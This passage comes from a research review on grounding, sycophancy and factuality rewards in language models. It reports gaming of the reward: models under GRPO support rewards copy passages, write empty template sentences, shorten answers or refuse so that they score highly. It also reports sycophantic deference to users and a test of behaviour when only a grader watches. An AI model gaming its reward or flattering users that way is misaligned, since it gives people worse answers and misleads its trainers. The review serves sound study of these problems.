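More reasoning helps somewhat. According to *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning raised GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on questions that presuppose false claims from 41.0% to 60.7%, but raised Qwen3 32B's only from 67.2% to 70.7%.

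The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which tested search-equipped models on claims that had become false since their training. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed a claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna had run one search and opened none of the 18 results. When it searched with its own search tool, Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of cases.

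Walters and colleagues then tested whether models made fewer errors when they were given the current page than when they had to find it among search results. On 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 when it had to find the page and none when the page was in the prompt. GPT-OSS 20B went from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt. No user in these prompts said they believed the outdated claim, so the errors can occur without a tendency to please the user. For the two larger models, the main problem was apparently that they hadn't read the evidence.

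### When search spoils a correct abstention

Search raised fact-checking accuracy by 27–42 points in Walters and colleagues' tests, where the claims had a current answer to find. When a question has no answer, search can make an assistant less likely to admit it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" The models rejected the false premise or otherwise abstained on 69.6% of these questions without search and 60.7% with it. On similar questions that did have answers, search raised accuracy from 50.8% to 65.3%.

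Much of the drop in average abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of them improved. Some models are therefore harmed, but the harm is smaller and less uniform than the overall average suggests.

The content of the search results made a much larger difference. The six models in this comparison correctly abstained on only 16–20% of unanswerable questions when every result appeared to support some answer, but on 89–99% when every result indicated that there was no answer. Pages of the second kind made up only 13–22% of the results, because people mostly write about what exists. Few web pages explain that tigers don't lay eggs, and few warranties list the clauses they don't contain. If an assistant keeps searching because it hasn't found such a statement, it will eventually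 find something that looks like an answer.

### Testing whether the user's approval matters

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested how much of this deference depends on the user. They gave multiple-choice questions on academic subjects to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. For the main tests, they kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model had found most plausible.

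The researchers first varied the source of the claim, presenting it as the user's own belief or attributing it to a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The models followed the professor, the textbook and the other credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than an unnamed acquaintance, so the user's identity had some effect. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%).

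In one variation, a lookup tool's result strongly influenced the models, but a user's report of that result influenced most of them nearly as much. A customer who writes "the warranty page says 24 months" might therefore sway an assistant that works from documents almost as much as the page itself would.

The researchers next made the user and a source disagree. In one prompt, a university professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed another. The researchers also swapped the two options so that neither side always had the more tempting one. When the models abandoned their original answer, they sided more often with the more credible source, often by a large margin. If they had mainly been trying to please the user, they should have chosen the user's option more often.

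The model might still adjust its answer because the user will read it, so another test varied who would see the answer. Half the prompts stated that the user would see it and could respond. The other half stated that only a private grader would see it and that the user would never find out. All the prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

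That result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers added a points game. One choice earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always earned 0.4. The best choice depended on the audience, so the game tested whether the models used that information when it affected their score. The researchers also asked the models directly who would see the reply.

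The private-grader test is good evidence that the model isn't trying to please whoever is watching, but weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from. A model that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement could still agree out of habit when no user is present.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

The last experiment looked inside two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers collected 512 examples per model in which it had given in to an unsupported user. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers. If $\ell$ is the loss on an answer, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by about

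$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

A large positive score means that removing the weight makes the sycophantic answer less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one in every ten million weights.

On new questions, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% and Qwen's from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size barely changed either rate. General abilities such as reading and coding changed little. But the models also became less responsive to reliable sources, which were not used to choose the weights.

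The table shows how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer; the model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer; the model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

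In Llama, the treatment reduced the useful influence by 53% and the harmful influence by 35%. The balance was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 25% and 42%. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights but not all of them, so a method that separates them may be possible.

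### Why less deference can mean less use of documents

The same link appears when researchers compare whole models. For this comparison, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added questions that each model had initially got wrong and had the user or the source endorse the correct answer, so half the suggestions were now right.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed a credible source | Odds of following the source, relative to the user |
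|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | about 1.4 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | about 14 times |

Opus 5 gave in to users much less often than Sonnet 5, so it would rank far ahead on a test of deference to users. But it was almost as reluctant to follow a credible source, even when the source was correct. Sonnet 5's odds of changing its answer depended far more on who was making the claim. These rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so Opus 5's 21% isn't a rate of sycophancy, and Sonnet 5's 98% includes errors it accepted from sources that looked trustworthy.

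Instructions against sycophancy produced the same trade-off within a single model. The system prompts warned only about the user, but they made the models less willing to follow reliable sources as well as the user. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. A likely reason is that the user's message and the documents reach the model as text in the same prompt, so an instruction that makes it keep its first answer makes it less likely to change that answer in response to either.

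Every prompt in the behavioural tests told the model to return only the letter of an option, so the tests can't show how a model would handle the disagreement in a full reply. An assistant answering a customer could write that the warranty gives 12 months, acknowledge that she expected 24, and ask whether she has a newer version. The tests also can't show whether a model that picks the user's option would have added a warning. Most importantly, the sources were single sentences such as "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as C", so the models had to decide whom to trust without a passage to read. A warranty also has a different kind of authority from a textbook, because it sets the terms of cover as well as describing them.

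*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models defer to the user when they have also been given a text. Its benchmark, CoPE-Bench, starts with questions that a model answers correctly from memory. It then adds a passage or short note that supports a different answer, and a user who insists on a third. Because all three answers differ, the model's reply shows whether it followed its memory, the text or the user. Five models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B, followed the text in only 32–52% of these conflicts. Qwen3.5-9B followed it 57.1% of the time when the user did not push an answer and 44.0% when the user did.

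Existing remedies improved one behaviour but worsened the other. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-9B and combine cases with and without a competing claim.

| Method | Followed the user's false claim | Followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Rewriting the prompt to filter out opinion | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Boosting the influence of the context on each word | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| He and colleagues' method | 6.0% | 60.2% |

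Their method first has the model quote the parts of the prompt that contain the user's pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. It then adjusts how much attention the model pays to each while it writes the answer. If the user's claim has a share $s$ of the attention, multiplying its weight by $\lambda$ changes the share to

$$s'=\frac{\lambda s}{1+(\lambda-1)s}.$$

With the $\lambda$ of 0.3 that the researchers used for Qwen3.5-9B, a claim with 30% of the attention would drop to about 11%. The method raises the relevant text's share of attention in a similar way. Applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen words removed the benefit, so the gain came from distinguishing the user's pressure from the evidence. Ignoring the user's claim completely lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 92.9% when the user was right.

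A plain instruction also helped considerably, provided that it covered both the user's claims and the supplied text. In a version of the test where the claim and the text arrived after the model had answered, Qwen3.8-27B followed the text 31.2% of the time. A system prompt explaining the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims raised this to 61.3%, and adjusting the model's attention raised it to 75.3%. The prompts that made models less likely to change their answers in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's study mentioned only the user.

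CoPE-Bench always counts the supplied text as correct, even though its conflicting texts are deliberately false. Like Bi and colleagues' training on altered passages, it therefore rewards faithfulness to a false document and would penalise a model that correctly rejected it.

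## What happens when only support from the sources is rewarded

Rewarding a model for following its sources can go wrong even when every source is true. If the reward is the support rate itself, even the copied battery sentence from the warranty gets the highest reward. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models on this kind of reward, and the models raised their scores by copying, writing less, writing emptier sentences or refusing to answer.

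### Why copying raises the score

The models wrote fairly long answers to open questions, with retrieved passages in the prompt. A small checking model estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence, and a sentence passed if the estimate was 0.5 or higher. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words that matched the passages exactly. They treated almost all other sentences as the model's own writing.

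Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are the model's own. The checker passes a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the written ones. The reward is the share of all sentences that pass:

$$R=\frac{n_c s_c+n_a s_a}{n}.$$

If $\rho=n_c/n$ is the share of sentences that are copied, then $n_a/n=1-\rho$, and

$$R=\rho s_c+(1-\rho)s_a=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

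Whenever copied sentences pass more often than sentences the model writes itself, copying more raises the reward. If the model's own sentences pass at a rate of $s_a=0.80$ and copied ones at $s_c=0.95$, increasing the copied share from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the reward from 0.860 to 0.905, although the model's own writing is no more reliable than before.

The gap between the two rates is large in practice. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker failed 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. The gap also appears when people do the checking. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people marked the errors, 12.2% of written sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is safer, but a copied sentence is reliable because of its source, so it isn't evidence that the model can support what it writes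 itself.

The incentive also favors sentences that closely resemble the passages without copying them word for word. Among sentences written rather than copied, the checker passed 91% of the third most similar to the passages and 75% of the third least similar.

### What training on the reward did

The table shows results on ASQA from Pham and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise this reward. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the model's response.

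| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
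| DPO on pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO almost maximised the reward but made the answers much worse. By the end, 81% of them contained no sentence that the model had written itself. Copying explains only part of the rise in reward, because at the original support rates even fully copied answers would have averaged only about 96. The model must also have chosen sentences that were more likely to count as supported, which is easier in an answer of 14 words.

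Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B instead learned to follow a template, with sentences such as "A film was made," and copied only 4.6% of its words. Its reward reached 99.8, while its exact-match score fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. A stronger penalty would probably not have solved these problems, because a larger $\beta$ weakens both the shortcuts and the legitimate improvement.

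Pham and colleagues made the copy penalty proportional to the share of copied words and set it just high enough to cancel the advantage of copying. The model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. Its average reward was 92.0, so the checker must have passed most of these refusals as supported statements. Many of the "empty" sentences are probably the same refusals, because a checker can accept "The passages do not contain the answer" without seeing any passages. Across all the models and question sets, 47.2% of this method's refusals were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

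Training the model with DPO to prefer the better-supported answer also made it copy more of the passages' wording, even when the two answers in each training pair copied almost the same amount.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also saw answers shorten in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models with a reward based mainly on support and tested them on FACTS Grounding. The average answer from Xiaomi's MiMo-7B went from 14.2 claims to 6.2, while the share of claims with support rose from 85.2% to 95.4%. Supported claims per answer therefore fell from 12.1 to 5.9, so the answers lost more than three supported claims for each unsupported one removed. Qwen3-4B's answers shrank from 8.5 claims to 4.5. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the countermeasures they tried, including a penalty for thin answers, did not fully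 resolve it.

The reward didn't favor answers that kept the claims the customer needed. A shorter answer isn't always worse, though, and she may not want 12 claims about her warranty.

### One score for a whole answer

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, regardless of the quality of the sentence it is in. Suppose the model samples two answers to one question. Answer A has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one copied sentence, so it scores 1. Answer B also has two supported sentences in the model's own words, but its third sentence is unsupported, so it scores 2/3. After standardising, every sentence in A gets an advantage of +1 and every sentence in B gets −1. Training therefore reinforces A's copied sentence and discourages B's two supported sentences. The model also learns to write less, because deleting B's unsupported sentence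 would raise its score to 1.

Pham and colleagues checked how often this happens by sampling eight answers per question from the untrained models. In answers that scored above or below their group's average, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of the supported, non-empty sentences that the models had written themselves, but also nearly as large a share of the copied sentences (72.0%) and 58.8% of the empty ones. It would have discouraged most unsupported sentences, reinforcing only 20.7% of them.

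*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in answers to financial questions. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in an answer were wrong, but 94.7% of the groups of eight sampled answers included at least one with an error, so penalizing a whole answer mostly penalizes correct text. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the share of correct claims raised the proportion of answers free of unsupported claims from 34.6% to 91.7%. But the answers scored only 51.1 out of 100 for preserving the information in the original model's answers.

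Their remedy gives each wrong token an advantage of −1 and divides an equal amount of positive credit among the tokens of supported claims. If an answer has 5 wrong tokens and 95 supported ones, each supported token gets $5/95\approx0.05$. The remedy raised the information score to 57.9 and the share of error-free answers to 92.5%. On RAGTruth it made more answers error-free than GRPO did, but its information score was slightly lower (71.1 versus 73.8). Locating the errors precisely did not stop the answers from losing information, though some of that information should have been removed, since most of the original answers contained errors.

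Rewarding individual reasoning steps doesn't prevent empty ones, either. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* rewarded each faithful step of a model's reasoning, but needed an extra penalty because models could earn the reward with correct steps that added no information.

### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both what earns the reward and what GRPO compares. It scores each sentence in four steps:

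1. **Copying.** If at least half of the sentence's words fall inside word-for-word matches with the passages, it earns nothing.
2. **Emptiness.** The checker reads the sentence with the question in place of the passages. If the sentence still passes, it earns nothing.
3. **Support.** The checker estimates the probability $p$ that the passages support the sentence. At or below 0.5 the sentence earns nothing. Above 0.5 it earns
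$$\phi(p)=1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5},$$
which gives 0.58 at $p=0.75$, 0.85 at $p=0.9$ and 1 at certainty.
4. **Comparison.** The method takes the credits of all the sentences in all eight sampled answers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a sentence receives that sentence's result as its advantage.

A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest possible credit, so it also has the lowest advantage in the group. That advantage is negative if at least one other sentence earned credit. The table applies this to answers A and B, assuming the checker assigns full confidence to every supported sentence.

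| Sentence | GRPO's advantage | ASC's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: two supported sentences of the model's own | +1 | +0.71 each |
| A: one copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| B: two supported sentences of the model's own | −1 | +0.71 each |
| B: one unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

Pham and colleagues trained four models with ASC on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on new questions from those two sets and on three sets not used in training, which makes 20 combinations of model and question set. Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different family than the checker, judged whether the passages supported the written sentences. The figures below are averages over the five question sets, before and after training.

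| Model | Written sentences without support | Supported written sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

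In all 20 combinations, the error rate fell, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose, by a median of 46%. The number of unsupported written sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20, so the extra sentences don't explain the lower error rate.

Human annotators found a similar improvement. On 250 everyday questions, without knowing which model had written what, they judged 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% for the ASC version. Gemma's rates on the same question set were 27.9% and 17.4%, so the error rates in the table are probably somewhat too low.

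Both new tests helped. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B copied 33% of its words, more than it did before any training. Without the emptiness test, its error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, was 7.5% instead of 3.7%.

The main weakness is that the copying test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The models showed little sign of exploiting this. Near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations, and the models' sentences did not cluster just below the copying threshold. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model trained for longer might learn to exploit weaknesses that these models did not.

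### Whether the answers got better

Fewer errors and more supported sentences do not guarantee a more useful answer, so Pham and colleagues had two models, Gemma and Mistral Small 3.2, compare whole answers. They instructed the models to judge which answer served a reader better, weigh errors heavily, and give no credit for quotation or length. Each model saw every pair in both orders. "Sentence reward" in the table is a simpler method that compares sentences as ASC does but credits any supported sentence, even if it is copied or empty. Key points are the main points of reference answers, which three of the question sets supply.

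| Training | Reward | Win rate against the original model (Gemma / Mistral) | Key points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | – | 45.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.7 | 43.6% / 43.4% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 90.2 | 34.8% / 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence reward | 92.2 | 49.5% / 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6 | 51.0% / 49.1% | 46.8% |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means equal quality. The method with the highest reward did not produce the best answers, and ASC roughly matched the original model. Two human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and called the rest ties. This leans towards ASC, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

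The simpler sentence reward deserves more credit than Pham and colleagues give it. Its average error rate was slightly lower than ASC's on three of the four models, and the judges rated it almost as highly. They discount many of its results because the models' copying rose by a median of 3.8 percentage points, just above the paper's 3-point limit for a shortcut. When Pham and colleagues raised that limit to 10 points, ASC had the lowest error rate among the methods without a shortcut in only 8 of the 20 combinations. So most of the recovery in quality may have come from comparing sentences instead of whole answers. The clearest benefit of testing for copying and emptiness is that the models wrote more supported sentences of their own.

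### A fault in the measure

These results favour the view that badly specified rewards cause much of the apparent conflict between grounding and helpfulness. Plain GRPO made Qwen3.5-9B's answers less useful while their support rate approached 100%, because the support rate didn't measure what the researchers wanted. When they changed which sentences earned credit, the same kind of training made the model's writing more faithful with no measurable loss of quality.

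It is harder to explain why quality did not rise, since the answers had fewer errors and about 50% more supported sentences. One likely reason is that errors were already rare in the Qwen models. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B made between 0.07 and 0.20 unsupported statements of its own per answer, so in most pairs the judges had no such error to penalize.

ASC's tests also don't check whether a sentence helps answer the question. The smaller Qwen model trained with ASC was asked about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. It correctly explained the state and federal rules, then added a sentence about choosing between a lump sum and annual payments. The passage supported that sentence, so it could earn full credit even though the question was about tax. This fits the small rise in key points covered, from 45.0% to 46.8%. Even a reward for support that carefully excludes copying needs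 a separate measure of usefulness.

ASC also made the models worse at declining when the passages lacked an answer. They answered most of the questions that the original models had rightly declined, and in those cases Gemma usually chose the refusal, so ASC's win rate was only 32.3%. In the warranty example, ASC would give no credit to the copied battery sentence or, if the checker worked, to the confident yes. But "The warranty doesn't mention water damage" would get credit only if the checker accepted it when given the warranty and rejected it when given only the question. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate objective for refusals.

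The experiment does little to settle the argument about people's preferences. The judges followed a rubric about what serves a reader, and nobody asked users who hoped for a particular answer which response they preferred. The original models could evidently become more faithful without becoming less useful, but further gains in faithfulness could still make them less useful.

### When a reader wants the source's own words

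Some researchers deliberately encourage copying. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that a quoted passage is its own evidence, whereas a reader has to check a paraphrase against the source. They are thinking of medicine, where a patient or a doctor facing a rare disease may not know enough to notice that a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

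One group of researchers used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copied heavily from the source passage, with data built from 365 questions. After this training, Llama-3-8B followed the passage 92.8% of the time on FaithEval, a test with deliberately false statements in its passages. Bi and colleagues' Context-DPO, trained on 18,000 examples, reached 80.2%. When the passages were true, average accuracy across three models on the harder questions of another test rose from 84.5% to 94.4%.

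This result doesn't contradict Pham and colleagues' findings, because it measures whether a model reaches the answer in the passage, not whether the model's own sentences are reliable. Long and colleagues also attached correct final answers to the preferred examples and wrong ones to some of the rejected examples, so copying may not explain all of the improvement. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may repeat a source's errors word for word.

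Strict copying also reads badly. When Long and colleagues had Mistral-7B build answers by selecting and reordering sentences from the source, the answers had an average perplexity of 47.3, compared with 18.8 for ordinary answers with citations. Perplexity uses a language model to measure how unnatural text is. A looser method, in which the model revised its draft after feedback, lowered perplexity to 21.0 and kept most of the gain in faithfulness.

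Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what readers gain and lose from quotation. Annotators rated answers to 480 questions and checked the citations. The answers ranged from lists of source extracts to free rewriting. Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% as the answers moved away from the sources' wording, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and a sentence took up to three times as long to verify. Simply paraphrasing a quoted answer added more than 40% to the checking time.

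Quotation failed most clearly when the reader needed a conclusion. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave four accurate quotations about the films and their directors but didn't say no. Quoted answers also averaged 57 words, compared with 33 when a system could condense the sources and draw conclusions from them.

Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation where mistakes would be serious and readers can use the source as written, as when lawyers search case documents or doctors read patient histories. If mistakes would be serious but the reader needs simpler language, as when a patient reads her own medical record, they recommend careful rewording. They tested systems from 2024, and newer models may reword more reliably, but readers still have to check a paraphrase against its source.

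If the phone customer is asking whether to pay for a repair, she needs a plain conclusion. If the manufacturer has rejected her claim, she needs the exact clause, because a dispute may depend on a phrase such as "manufacturing defects". The best reply could be a conclusion in the assistant's own words followed by the clause, but ASC would discourage quoting the clause by giving it the lowest advantage in its group.

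In Pham and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B copied most of its words from the sources after plain GRPO but included far fewer of the known answers than before. This casts doubt on their suggestion that plain support rewards already suit applications that prefer quotation. A system that quotes still needs a reward for choosing the passage the reader asked about.

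## Putting accuracy and usefulness into one reward

A reward based only on support does not train a model to write full or relevant answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta tried to correct this by adding terms for detail and quality to the support score. Chen, Asai and colleagues kept a single pass-or-fail check and relied on the KL penalty to preserve answer quality.

In both studies, a model writes long answers from memory, and a checker compares each answer with pages from a web search that the model can't access. Both rewards therefore target factuality rather than faithfulness to a document, and the model can't raise its score by copying from them.

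### Three terms and the shortcuts they block

Suppose an answer makes $T$ claims and the retrieved pages support $F$ of them. The composite reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W,$$

where $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is roughly the support rate, with 1 added to $T$ to avoid dividing by zero. It discourages false claims, but a model can score well on it by writing very little, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than 50.

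The second term blocks that shortcut by rewarding each supported claim, with a smaller reward for each additional one. But it also rewards true claims that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The third term discourages such answers because a judge should prefer one about Wildes.

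The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ determine how much added detail and quality can make up for lower accuracy in the reward. Suppose one answer has five claims, all supported, another has 20 claims, 16 of them supported, and the judge gives both the same verdict.

| | 5 of 5 supported | 16 of 20 supported |
|---|---|---|
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.833 | 0.762 |
| $\log(1+F)$ | 1.792 | 2.833 |
| Reward at $\lambda=0$ | 0.833 | 0.762 |
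| Reward at $\lambda=0.01$ | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| Reward at $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.013 | 1.045 |

The two answers tie when

$$\lambda=\frac{0.833-0.762}{2.833-1.792}\approx0.07.$$

Above that value, the long answer wins despite its four unsupported claims. It also wins at $\mu=0.1$ if the judge prefers it, even at $\lambda=0$, because the preference adds 0.1 to its score and the gap is only 0.071.

The same formula shows when a model should risk one more claim. If the claim has probability $p$ of being supported, adding it raises the expected first term when

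$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1},\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

After five supported claims, the model gains by adding a sixth only if it is at least 83% likely to be supported. At $\lambda=0.1$ the threshold falls to about 75%. A larger detail term therefore encourages more guessing.

### What each term contributed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, then trained it with GRPO on synthetic questions, such as how credit-card interest works. During training, the original Llama model acted as judge, comparing its own answer with that of the model being trained. Its instructions were not to focus on factual accuracy or let length influence its judgment. For the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

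The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The DPO model learned from pairs in which the better-supported answer was the chosen one.

| Training | Support rate | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, first term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
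| With detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With the judge ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main results come from the model trained with the judge but without the detail term. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell by 23.1 percentage points, and its answers had 23% more supported claims. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both and added the hospital's address.

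Even with the detail term switched off, the first term gives longer answers a higher score when the support rate stays the same, which may explain the increase in detail. Five supported claims out of five score 0.83, while 20 out of 20 score 0.95.

Adding the judge to the first term raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered the support rate by only 1.6 points. The detail term was less useful. Without the judge, it produced the highest support rate in the table but the lowest win rate, because the model added true general statements that had little to do with the question. With the judge and the larger $\lambda$, answers had 88% more supported claims than the original model's, but also more unsupported claims than under any other reward. GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers to these more often than not.

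The main model's win rate also varied between question sets. It won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, but only 50.4% on fact-seeking instructions from real users. No humans rated the answers.

### True claims that miss the question

The judge's term is too small to rule out answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Forty true claims about immigration law would earn $40/41\approx0.98$ without the judge's approval, which is more than the 0.86 that an answer about Wildes himself would earn with 16 of 20 claims supported and the judge's approval.

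In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour when they retrained a model with this reward. Asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, their model replied that it might have no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the first term and zero for relevance. That training run left out the judge's term, but a second run that included it gave similar results on their benchmarks.

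Their retraining did not reproduce the original gains. The support rate rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell. They used about a tenth of the original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so they say the result applies to a small training budget and does not refute the method.

They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the retrained model's biographies. Training may not have caused these claims, since by their figures the average per biography fell from about 1.4 before training to 1.1 after it.

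The checker is another source of error. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward that relies on the checker will therefore also teach a model to leave out some claims that the evidence supports.

### One error and the reward is zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise. Their checker reads the whole answer at once, so training processes answers two to four times as fast as with a reward that checks each claim separately.

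Adding irrelevant facts doesn't increase this reward, so the Leon Wildes shortcut doesn't work. But adding useful detail doesn't increase it either, and each extra claim is another chance to fail. If every claim has an independent 95% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time, while "I don't know" always passes.

The KL penalty protects useful detail. At the exact optimum described earlier, training with the pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a question by the same factor. If the original model wrote one detailed answer twice as often as one short answer, and both pass, the trained model should do the same. The composite reward changes those odds whenever the two answers have different scores. Answers will still become shorter on average under the pass-or-fail reward, because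 short ones pass more often.

Real training doesn't always reach that optimum. In one experiment, a $\beta$ of 0.001 was too low, and the model got its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without a comparable loss of quality, so the safe value apparently varies.

The table compares rewards on two sizes of Qwen3. The hallucination rate is the average for biographies and for questions about a wider range of subjects. In AlpacaEval, a model judge, here GPT-4.1, compares answers to everyday instructions. The scores shown are corrected for length.

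| Reward | Hallucination rate, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Hallucination rate, 4B | AlpacaEval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Quality rating from a model judge | 65.4% | 55.0 | 68.1% | 42.3 |
| Continuous score for supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 38.4 |
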